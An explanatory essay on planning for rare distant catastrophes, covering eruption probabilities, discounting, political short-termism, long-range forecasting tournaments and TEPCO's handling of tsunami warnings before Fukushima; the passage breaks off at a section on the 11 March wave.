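# Foreseeing distant catastrophes and paying to prevent them: how institutions plan across generations

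## Why distant catastrophes are hard to foresee and to pay for

Some catastrophes, such as very large volcanic eruptions, are unlikely in any given year but likely over enough centuries. Volcanologists grade explosive eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), a broadly logarithmic scale. Newhall, Self and Robock (2018), in *Anticipating future Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI) 7 eruptions and their chilling impacts*, put the worldwide rate of VEI 7 eruptions at one or two per millennium. Mount Tambora in Indonesia produced one in 1815, and 1816 became known as the "Year without a Summer" because of the disturbed climate that followed. The geoscience magazine Eos mentions another in the same region, at Samalas in 1257, which may have helped start the centuries of cold known as the Little Ice Age.

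Newhall and colleagues accept that no observatory or community will stay on high alert for something so rare. But because the next such eruption could come at any time and affect the whole world, they recommend modest new monitoring and response planning. This is preventive investment, which means spending now to make a later harm less likely or less severe. It depends on foresight, the ability to identify a possible event, estimate its probability and predict its effects.

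### The arithmetic of rare events

At the lower of the two rates, one eruption per thousand years, the annual probability of an eruption is 0.1%. People commonly call this a "1-in-1,000-year" event, which is misleading if it suggests that eruptions come at regular intervals. If the probability stays constant and one year has no influence on the next, the chance of at least one eruption in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the annual probability. With *p* at 0.001, the chance is roughly 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. At two eruptions per thousand years, these figures rise to 18% and 86%.

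At the lower rate, the chance of a catastrophe during a four-year term is 0.4%, so a government that ignored the danger would finish its term without one about 249 times out of 250.

Analysts compare such a danger with others by its expected loss, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose, for illustration, that an eruption would do $1 trillion of damage. At a probability of 0.1% a year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and a measure that halved the damage would have an expected benefit of $500 million a year.

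Much of that benefit lies in the future, and economists usually count a future benefit for less than a present one. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which they reduce it, and the present value is what remains. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the discount rate. Avoiding $1 billion of harm in 100 years therefore justifies spending up to about $370 million today at a rate of 1%, but only about $52 million at 3%.

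In *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, González-Ricoy gives two respectable reasons for discounting. Later generations may be richer, so a given sum matters less to them, and money spent on one long-term project could have been invested profitably elsewhere. It is disputed whether either reason holds across many centuries, and the proposal to cool the magma under Yellowstone makes that dispute hard to avoid.

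The case for preparing also depends on whether a catastrophe is distant because it is rare or because it cannot happen until much later. An eruption could come next year, so the expected benefit of preparing for it starts as soon as the preparations are ready. If the $500 million a year in the example continued for ever, its present value at a 3% discount rate would be about $17 billion, with nearly 60% of that coming from the first thirty years. At 1%, the total would be $50 billion, with about a quarter coming from the first thirty years. A good part of the case for preparing therefore rests on benefits to people already alive. If a harm cannot occur for several centuries, all the benefit of preventing it goes to people not yet born.

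### From a warning to a working defence

Preventing a catastrophe takes more than a correct calculation. Someone must first foresee the event, which for eruptions requires geologists who can date old deposits and estimate from them how often eruptions occur. Others must believe the warning, including people with the authority to act on it, and when a danger crosses borders it may be unclear who has that authority. Those people must then find the money, despite competing needs that are visible this year. Finally, the measure must keep working after those who began it have retired or died, so instruments need repair, stocks need replacing, and new staff need to learn what they are for.

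All five links must hold, so a strong one does little to make up for a broken one. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time.

*Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014), a lecture by a New Zealand professor of public policy, points out that even the most far-sighted leaders cannot bind their successors. Boston's examples include offices that governments set up to think ahead. The Central Policy Review Staff in London lasted from 1970 to 1983, the Priorities Review Staff in Canberra from 1973 to 1976, and the Planning Council in Wellington from 1976 to 1991. Boston also observes that governments have less reason to bear a project's cost today if a later government may abandon it before it delivers its benefits.

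### Obstacles of knowledge, motive and institutions

Political short-termism is the tendency of governments to favour near benefits over larger distant ones. John and MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* divides the causes of short-termism into what political actors know, what they want, and the institutions around them, which can defeat even a well-informed and well-meaning official. John and MacAskill are philosophers who advocate longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it, but their diagnosis does not depend on that view. Boston, who writes from the field of public administration, sorts the causes in much the same way, into the human condition, uncertainty, and political and institutional factors.

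We know little about these catastrophes because they are rare. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2018) estimates that "super-eruptions", a class well above Tambora's, recur about once in 17,000 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years. The chance of one in the next century could be nearly 2% or as little as 0.2%, and the central estimate is much higher than earlier ones. Sometimes the cause is also in doubt. In AD 774–775 the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, jumped by about 12 parts per thousand in the growth ring of a cedar, according to Macquarie University's *How ancient trees are warning us about the next enormous solar storm*. Scientists call such spikes Miyake events and mostly attribute them to enormous solar flares, though The Conversation's *Radioactive traces in tree rings reveal Earth's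 history of unexplained radiation storms* lists supernovae and comets among the rival explanations. Another one today would wreck power grids and satellites. If they occur at random about once in a thousand years, the chance is 1% per decade, but nobody has ever observed one with modern instruments.

Some reluctance to act on such evidence is reasonable. A benefit that may never come has a lower expected value than a certain one of the same size, so John and MacAskill consider it rational to discount uncertain benefits, though they say better information would reduce this discounting. They distinguish it from errors such as responding more to vivid dangers than to abstract trends, or saving effort by repeating what worked in the recent past, which is a bad guide to events no one alive remembers.

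The more familiar obstacle is motive, because the costs of prevention fall now on identifiable people, while the benefits go mostly to others who are neither their friends nor their family. In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, Caney repeats a remark attributed to David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director. In 1981, Stockman reportedly saw no reason to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in 2010", referring to the finances of Social Security, the American public pension scheme.

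Selfishness and impatience explain less of people's reluctance to pay for distant benefits than they seem to. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) asked Americans about a Social Security reform that would immediately raise taxes and trim benefits to avert a funding crisis. Support was nearly 20 percent higher among respondents told that the crisis was five years away than among those told it was forty years away. Most of this apparent impatience was doubt that politicians would keep the bargain, since the gap shrank when the researchers assured people that the reform would be easy to carry out, and it appeared only among respondents with little trust in government.

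That result may not hold for longer delays. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024), a review of empirical studies, reports a Finnish experiment in which support dropped significantly for policies whose benefits lay 20 to 30 years off, regardless of people's level of political trust. Even forty years is short compared with the centuries that may pass before a VEI 7 eruption. Doubt about whether policies will deliver their promised benefits is probably a large part of the problem, but nobody has shown that it is the whole problem.

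Elected officials usually plan two to five years ahead, according to John and MacAskill, and official estimates of a law's cost rarely extend beyond a decade. Yearly budgets and short-term performance targets give officials a reason to bring benefits forward and postpone costs. Elections presumably do the same, although studies disagree about whether politicians invest less as a vote approaches. Caney stresses that children and the unborn cannot object by voting. Governments also have few ways to make credible commitments, so taxpayers can reasonably suspect that money raised for a distant purpose will be spent on something else.

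The three groups overlap. Distrust of government, for example, can be classed as a motive, because it leads voters to reject taxes, or as an institutional fault, because governments can easily break their promises. The distinction is still useful in practice because officials need both accurate forecasts and enough money, and improving one does not make up for lacking the other.

### When democracies do invest

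Elections do not make short-termism inevitable, since democracies vary in how much they suffer from it. González-Ricoy notes that they differ greatly in how much debt they build up, how much they spend on education and how well they preserve their forests. Dictatorship is not the obvious remedy either. Philosophy News reports that democracies provide better for future generations than autocracies do on forests, public finances and early education.

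The political scientist Alan Jacobs gives the most careful account of the variation in *The Politics of When* (2008). He defines a policy investment as a choice to accept near-term costs to avoid larger losses later, and looks for such choices in pension reform. In 1977 the United States enacted what was then its largest single peacetime tax increase, worth more than 0.4% of national income a year at first, to build up a surplus for the baby boomers' retirement. In 1983, two years after Stockman's reported remark and under the same president, it imposed further tax rises and benefit cuts worth over half a percent of national income a year until 1989. Britain's 1986 reform mostly postponed the costs, with cuts to future pensions that took full effect only in 2010.

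Electoral safety cannot explain the difference. Margaret Thatcher had a huge majority and a divided opposition, while Jimmy Carter and Reagan were first-term presidents with low to modest approval ratings. Jacobs concludes that some protection from angry voters is necessary for a policy investment but not sufficient, and he looks for the rest of the explanation in organised groups such as unions and employers' federations. These groups follow the long term, but their first preference is to pass a future burden to somebody else. The governing party's allies can often do so where power is concentrated. But when many actors can block a law, as in the American Congress, each group may find that it cannot escape the future cost and accept a smaller one now.

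Boston is less hopeful about such blocking points and thinks they make long-term agreement much harder when politics is polarised and trust is low. The two positions are compatible, since Jacobs expects no change where groups can block one another and politicians have no protection from electoral pressure.

Pensions are also a favourable case, because the future pensioners already exist and their number is easy to forecast. Jacobs developed the argument in his 2011 book *Governing for the long term*, which identifies three obstacles to a policy investment: electoral risk, the difficulty of prediction and interest groups' preference for shifting burdens. A VEI 7 eruption is hard to predict, and it threatens everyone a little but no organised group in particular, so there may be nobody to press for the investment.

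Even the pension reforms needed more adjustment over time than they received. The 1983 projections showed the system staying solvent until 2060. By 2014, Boston reported, the main fund was expected to run out around 2033, and politicians were putting off the correction. He cites the programme both as evidence that democracies can plan ahead and as a classic example of their failure to do so.

### Ten cases and the links they test

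The ten cases below are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. They include failures, programmes that won funding and one proposal that did not, because failures alone could not show what success requires. They also vary in the kind of danger and in how long people must stay attentive to it. Most are relevant to more than one link of the chain, and the table lists the link for which each is most useful.

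| Case | Link it chiefly tests |
|---|---|
| Forecasting tournaments on catastrophes decades ahead | Foresight: how well people can estimate such probabilities |
| The tsunami warnings before the Fukushima nuclear accident | Belief, and the authority to act on a warning |
| Britain's risk register and its pandemic planning | The step from a recognised danger to the right preparations |
| Voters and spending on disaster preparedness | Money: what politicians gain or lose by spending it |
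| The search for dangerous asteroids | Foresight, and the money to improve it |
| Flood protection in the Netherlands | Money and upkeep across generations |
| Finland's repository for nuclear waste | Money and upkeep for a harm that may lie millennia away |
| The proposal to cool the magma under Yellowstone | Money for a project that nobody has funded |
| Shulman and Thornley's calculation | Money: how much a government should pay |
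| Commissioners and laws for future generations | Authority and upkeep on behalf of people not yet born |

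## Forecasting catastrophes decades ahead: what the tournaments found

Old deposits give geologists a record of past eruptions, but there is no comparable record for nuclear war or man-made disease, so governments that want a probability for these rely on people's judgement. Researchers test that judgement in forecasting tournaments, where many people assign probabilities to the same precisely worded questions and are scored once the outcomes are known.

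### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose Anna gives an event a 90% chance and Ben gives it 60%. If it happens, Anna scores 0.01 and Ben 0.16. If it does not, Anna scores 0.81 and Ben 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

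Under the rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but states *f* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. One good score may be luck, so the method needs many questions with known answers.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes does not work for extinction by 2100. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by then at 3%, and forecasters with strong records put it at 0.38%. If humanity is still here in 2100, those forecasts will score 0.0009 and 0.00001. A judge who had trusted both groups equally should then be 50.7% confident in the lower forecast. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the judge would need about 112 independent questions of this kind, all ending harmlessly. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog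 Astral Codex Ten, says that survival would not provide much evidence either way. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and in any case 2100 is too late for anyone drawing up a budget now.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts of bombs and borders

Researchers can check old forecasts without waiting decades for the outcomes, but some are hard to score. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked at predictions from the 1970s and 1980. One put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, close to the true figure of about 6.1 billion. Many others were too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy adds that even an exact forecast becomes hard to check if agencies stop measuring what it predicted.

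The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected better material in 1988 and 1997, when he asked small groups for forecasts up to 25 years ahead as a sideline to a larger project on political experts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts once the last outcomes were known, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 border changes and secessions.

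Nuclear proliferation and borders change slowly, and the researchers chose them to give forecasters a fair chance. They counted participants as experts on a subject if they had spent much of their career on it or, in 1997, if they had written about it. By this standard, there were fifteen experts on nuclear proliferation across the two years and nine on borders. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero.

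Tetlock and colleagues compared them with two mechanical rules. One predicted no change anywhere. The other gave every case a probability of change equal to the share of cases that did change, which nobody could have known in advance. The table gives the average Brier scores at 25 years, where lower is better.

| Subject | Experts | Other forecasters | Same probability for every case | No change |
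|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders and secession | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The proliferation experts did well because they picked out the right countries. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that later tested weapons (India, Pakistan and North Korea), while the other forecasters gave 52%. The experts also raised false alarms less often. When they put a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. They outperformed the mechanical rules only at 10 and 25 years, because almost nothing had changed at five years and predicting no change was hard to beat.

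Experts and non-experts forecast border changes equally well, and both did better than the rules. One plausible reason expertise didn't help is that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand what causes borders to change.

The study shows that some 25-year forecasting is possible, but not much more, since the proliferation result depends on three countries and fifteen experts. Tetlock and colleagues themselves describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

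Nuclear war was a harder question. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better, but a nuclear attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking. A single outcome cannot show whether the danger was small or the world was lucky. Even at an annual probability of 5%, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear attack.

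For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(*f*) when an event forecast with probability *f* happens, because it penalizes very low forecasts of disasters that occur more heavily than the Brier score does. If a disaster occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% receive nearly identical Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.998, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 6.9.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

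The 2022 tournament was larger and covered much worse events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October that year. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on questions that mostly resolve within two years.

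Karger describes the four stages in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next the organisers merged the teams so that each included both groups, and finally the teams read one another's forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning over the four stages.

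The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring for all dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and closer predictions scored better. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, notes that this kind of accuracy correlates with accuracy on short-range questions, but that nobody knows whether the correlation holds over decades.

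The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the median superforecaster put it at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For a catastrophe caused by AI, specialists said 12% and superforecasters about 2%. For one caused by nuclear weapons, the figures were 8% and 4%. The gaps were wider for extinction:

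| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Disease, natural or engineered | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Asteroids, solar flares and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 1 |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The figure of 84 deserves little weight. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on disease, reports that only seven specialists answered that question at the end. The organisers had kept the question out of team discussions because they feared participants would spread dangerous ideas, so nobody had to defend an answer.

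The near-perfect agreement on non-human causes is more informative, because experts who exaggerated every danger would have exaggerated these too. Karger attributes the agreement to the evidence, since scientists have data on asteroid impacts covering millions of years and can compute the orbits of many asteroids.

History suggests an annual probability of 0.3% to 0.35% for a natural epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, or 20–24% by 2100. Experts put the probability by 2100 at 8%, and superforecasters put it at 4%. Both groups started from roughly the same record and lowered their estimates to account for vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance, but by different amounts.

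The forecasters disagreed about which past events to count when estimating the risk from nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute describes several approaches in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. Some participants counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event in 77 years, which gives an annual probability of 1.3%. Others counted no events, because neither bombing came near the definition of a catastrophe. Some of this second group used the "rule of three", by which *n* years without an event imply an annual probability of at most about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). This gives an upper limit of 3.9%. One team found that such choices could change an estimate tenfold or more. The forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

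Forecasters can also agree without a shared record of past events. World production of staple crops has never fallen by anything like 70% within three years, but experts and superforecasters both gave about a 6% chance that a fall of at least that size would happen before 2100, as Williams reports in an article on the remaining questions.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. The format may be part of the reason. A superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten complained that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. Others recalled waiting a week or more for replies from anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and as a result many arguments lost their best advocates.

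In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to debate the risk. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. Karger says they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it and came to understand each other's arguments, but changed their estimates very little. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. Learning the answer to the best one they found would, on average, close the gap by about one percentage point.

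Much of their disagreement was about timing. When asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics were therefore not very confident that AI would turn out well, and a government planning beyond 2100 would get similar advice from both groups.

About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a particular interest in catastrophic risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to sign up for months of argument about it, so the experts' median forecasts may be higher than those of their professions as a whole.

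The wording of a question can matter even more. When the Institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. Practised forecasters are probably less affected by wording, but Karger concedes that researchers do not yet know how to elicit very small probabilities.

### What the first answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

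Both had badly underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). A fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level first reached in July 2025.

| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
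|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Brier scale, the Olympiad forecasts would score 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, close to the worst possible.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI, where change was fast, and more accurate on green technology, where it was slow. Which group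 to trust about a new danger may therefore depend on how fast the technology behind it is advancing, and that is part of what the groups disagree about.

The typical participant also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Over two or three years, then, most of this expertise added little to trend extrapolation, though Tetlock's proliferation experts had also needed more than five years to outperform the mechanical rules.

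### Does short-range skill carry over?

Governments would like to settle such disputes by listening to whoever has the better record, and Tetlock's study gives that idea some support. Proliferation experts were slightly ahead of the other forecasters at five years and further ahead at 25. But they were not ahead on every question. Their forecasts of nuclear war at 50 and 100 years were almost the same as everyone else's, so their record gave no reason to prefer a higher or lower figure.

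The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. The more accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of risk. Short-range skill may still be useful over longer periods, since nobody knows the right answers for 2100.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, seems to favour the lower estimates. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters also scored better than experts, though Hadshar points out that their lead came entirely from predicting other superforecasters' answers. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years,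 so they may already know each other's views.

More answers will arrive in 2030, and they will test skill over about eight years.

A newer study shows how rough even careful estimates remain. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answers were 5% from the experts and 1% from the superforecasters, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace*. Yet in 2022 the superforecasters in the tournament had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people, by 2050. Killing 800 million people cannot be more likely than killing at least 10 million, and the extra five years are too few to explain the difference. Although the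 two studies questioned different people at different times, the mismatch suggests that planners should treat both figures as approximate.

### What a budget office can do with two estimates

A budget office can keep both ends of the range, without deciding who is right, and calculate the probability at which its decision would change. Consider again a measure that would save $500 billion by halving the damage. Leaving discounting aside, the measure is worth buying for $2 billion if the probability is above 0.4%, so it is worth buying at both 1% and 5%. If it costs $30 billion, the probability must be above 6%, so it is not worth buying at either estimate. The dispute between experts and superforecasters affects the decision only when the cost is in between, such as $10 billion, where the threshold is 2%.

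If the office needs a single number, it should average the estimates, weighting each by how much it trusts it. It should include the experts' estimate even if it doubts them, because that estimate can still change the result considerably. If the office thinks the superforecasters' 1% is four times as likely to be right as the experts' 5%, the weighted average is 1.8%, nearly double the superforecasters' figure.

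Where geology or history provides a base rate, the office should start from it and make forecasters justify each adjustment. The record may be imprecise, as the ninefold range for super-eruptions shows, but it gives people who disagree a common starting point. A new technology may have no such record, and the forecasts of AI progress show how wrong forecasters can be when they expect slow change.

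Planners can also use scenarios, which do not require probabilities. Herman Kahn developed the method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Planners write several detailed and very different accounts of the future, then check how a proposed policy would fare in each. This can expose a plan that works only if events take the expected course, but not if officials settle on a single scenario, as Britain did with pandemics. Scenarios also don't show how much a finance ministry should spend, and a vivid one can seem more likely than it is.

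The two methods work best together, because a probability alone doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007. One thinks the regime will probably collapse but would almost certainly build a bomb if it survived, while the other thinks it will survive but probably not build one. News that the regime was secure should alarm the first person far more than the second. Officials seem to want that reasoning. Karger says American intelligence agencies experimented with crowd forecasts but never built them into their reports, partly because decision-makers wanted reasons as well as a number.

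People who disagree about probabilities can still agree on what to do. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such catastrophes, the tournament's experts and superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI. Experts and superforecasters also agree on some nuclear policies, such as the failsafe review, in which a nuclear-armed state searches its own systems for ways that a launch could happen by accident. According to Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, experts think such reviews would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and superforecasters think 10%. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people at 5%, and superforecasters put it at 1%, so the reviews would save at least 100,000 lives on average by the experts' figures and 10,000 by the superforecasters'. Even by the lower estimate, a review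 of existing systems would be worthwhile unless it were extraordinarily expensive.

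## The tsunami warnings before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, and three of its reactors melted down. Engineers at the station's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known for nearly three years of a calculation that a tsunami about as high could hit the plant. Unlike the tournament forecasters, they had geological evidence for their estimate and worked for the company that could have built the defences, but the estimate led to no changes at the plant.

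### Sand from the year 869

Japan's court historians recorded an earthquake and a giant tsunami that struck the north-east coast in 869, during the Jogan era. Their chronicle describes heavy damage to Taga Castle, near present-day Sendai, according to AIST, a national research institute. The chronicle does not show how far inland the water went or how often such waves come, so geologists looked for evidence in the ground.

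A large tsunami carries sand inland and leaves it as a thin sheet over marsh or mud. *The 869 Jogan tsunami deposit and recurrence interval of large-scale tsunami*, a 2001 paper, describes three such sheets under the Sendai plain and attributes one to the Jogan tsunami. Ash from a volcanic eruption in 915 lies just above that sheet and helps to date it. Later surveys traced the Jogan sand up to 3 km inland from the ninth-century shoreline at Sendai, and farther at Ishinomaki. They also found other sheets, laid down roughly a thousand years apart.

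By 2010, *Holocene Tsunami deposits along the Pacific coast, northeast Japan*, by Imaizumi, Miyauchi and colleagues, had reported sand from the Jogan tsunami at Namie, which borders one of the two towns where the Fukushima power station stands. If such tsunamis strike at random about once in a thousand years, a plant that runs for forty years has a 4% chance of being hit by one. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at AIST, had demanded to know why a panel on nuclear regulation had not mentioned Jogan.

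### The official estimate of 2002

The government's own warning came in the Earthquake Research Committee's *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について* (2002), a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides beneath northern Japan. It dealt with a different kind of earthquake, the "tsunami earthquake", in which the fault slips slowly, so people on land may feel only mild shaking before a very large wave arrives. The committee counted three along the trench in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, the last of which killed some 22,000 people.

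Three such earthquakes in 400 years is an average of one every 133 years, from which the committee calculated a 20% chance of another within thirty years. Each one breaks only about 200 km of the trench, which is about 800 km long, so the committee divided the rate by four for any particular stretch. That gave one every 530 years, or about a 6% chance within thirty years.

None of the three had struck off Fukushima. The committee reasoned that the plate boundary has the same structure along the whole trench, and that three examples were too few to show that these earthquakes happen only in certain places. It warned users that the record was thin and the probabilities inexact. In 2003 it graded its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, or "slightly low", according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State*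 (2022). Three years later the government's disaster-planning council excluded earthquakes off Fukushima from its plans because it had no confirmed record of repeated ones there.

A 6% chance of such an earthquake in thirty years was high by the standards of nuclear safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency's target for existing reactors was severe core damage no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. An earthquake every 530 years is about nineteen times as frequent. Even a manager who gave the assessment only a 10% chance of being right should have put the annual probability at 1 in 5,300, still nearly twice the target. These comparisons assume that the resulting wave would wreck a reactor, which one judge later doubted.

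Nobody had to act on the assessment. TEPCO based its tsunami defences on a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published five months before the assessment. The subcommittee responsible for the method included researchers from TEPCO and other power companies. The method assumed no source of tsunamis in the trench off Fukushima. TEPCO used it to raise the design height from 3.1 metres, set in 1966, to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, according to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

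### The calculation of 2008

TEPCO finally used the assessment because of a new regulatory guide, which from September 2006 required reactors to withstand any tsunami that could reasonably be expected in their lifetime, however rare. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told operators to check their existing plants. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, follows the consequences inside the company, mainly through court records that became public between 2017 and 2019.

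Around December 2007 TEPCO's civil engineers concluded that the check had to take the 2002 assessment into account. An affiliated company then modelled an earthquake like the one in 1896 off Fukushima, varying its details within reasonable limits. In spring 2008 it reported that the water could reach 15.7 metres above sea level. The ground under reactors 1 to 4 was at 10 metres. The civil engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall.

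The engineers' superiors were sceptical. Masao Yoshida, who headed the nuclear asset management department, later told government investigators that academics could call such a wave possible, but that this was no basis for designing anything. His deputy, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that the figure had made him uncomfortable and that he had thought it unrealistic to build defences against it. He also admitted that there had been no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

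On 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy chief nuclear officer, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 assessment and to leave the design height unchanged until the results came in. Makoto Takao, who had presented the engineers' work, testified that he "lost heart". His manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". Another engineer, Toshimichi Kaneto, expected the study to confirm a large wave and assumed that TEPCO would build defences a little late. All three testified after the disaster, so hindsight may have coloured their accounts, but company documents from 2008 and 2009 support them in outline.

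More study would have been prudent if something had protected the plant in the meantime, but it held up everything else. In July 2009 the civil engineers proposed a team drawn from several departments, since they knew about seawalls but not about reactors. A manager responsible for equipment questioned taking a problem with an "undetermined tsunami water level" to manufacturers who were already busy, and Sakai had to agree. His group could not settle the height until the Society finished its study, and the other departments would not plan measures without it.

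Rank made this worse because reactor specialists held the senior posts, and Yoshida called himself almost an amateur on tsunamis. The civil engineers apparently had only two chances to discuss the danger with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so they could meet senior colleagues in the smoking room.

NISA learned of the estimate only on 7 March 2011, at a meeting that lasted 30 or 40 minutes. On 3 March, TEPCO staff had met officials who were drafting a new edition of the long-term assessment. TEPCO asked them to change a passage that could be read to mean that earthquakes like Jogan had happened repeatedly, and the next draft, dated 8 March, added that the data were insufficient to tell whether they had.

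### The wave of 11 March

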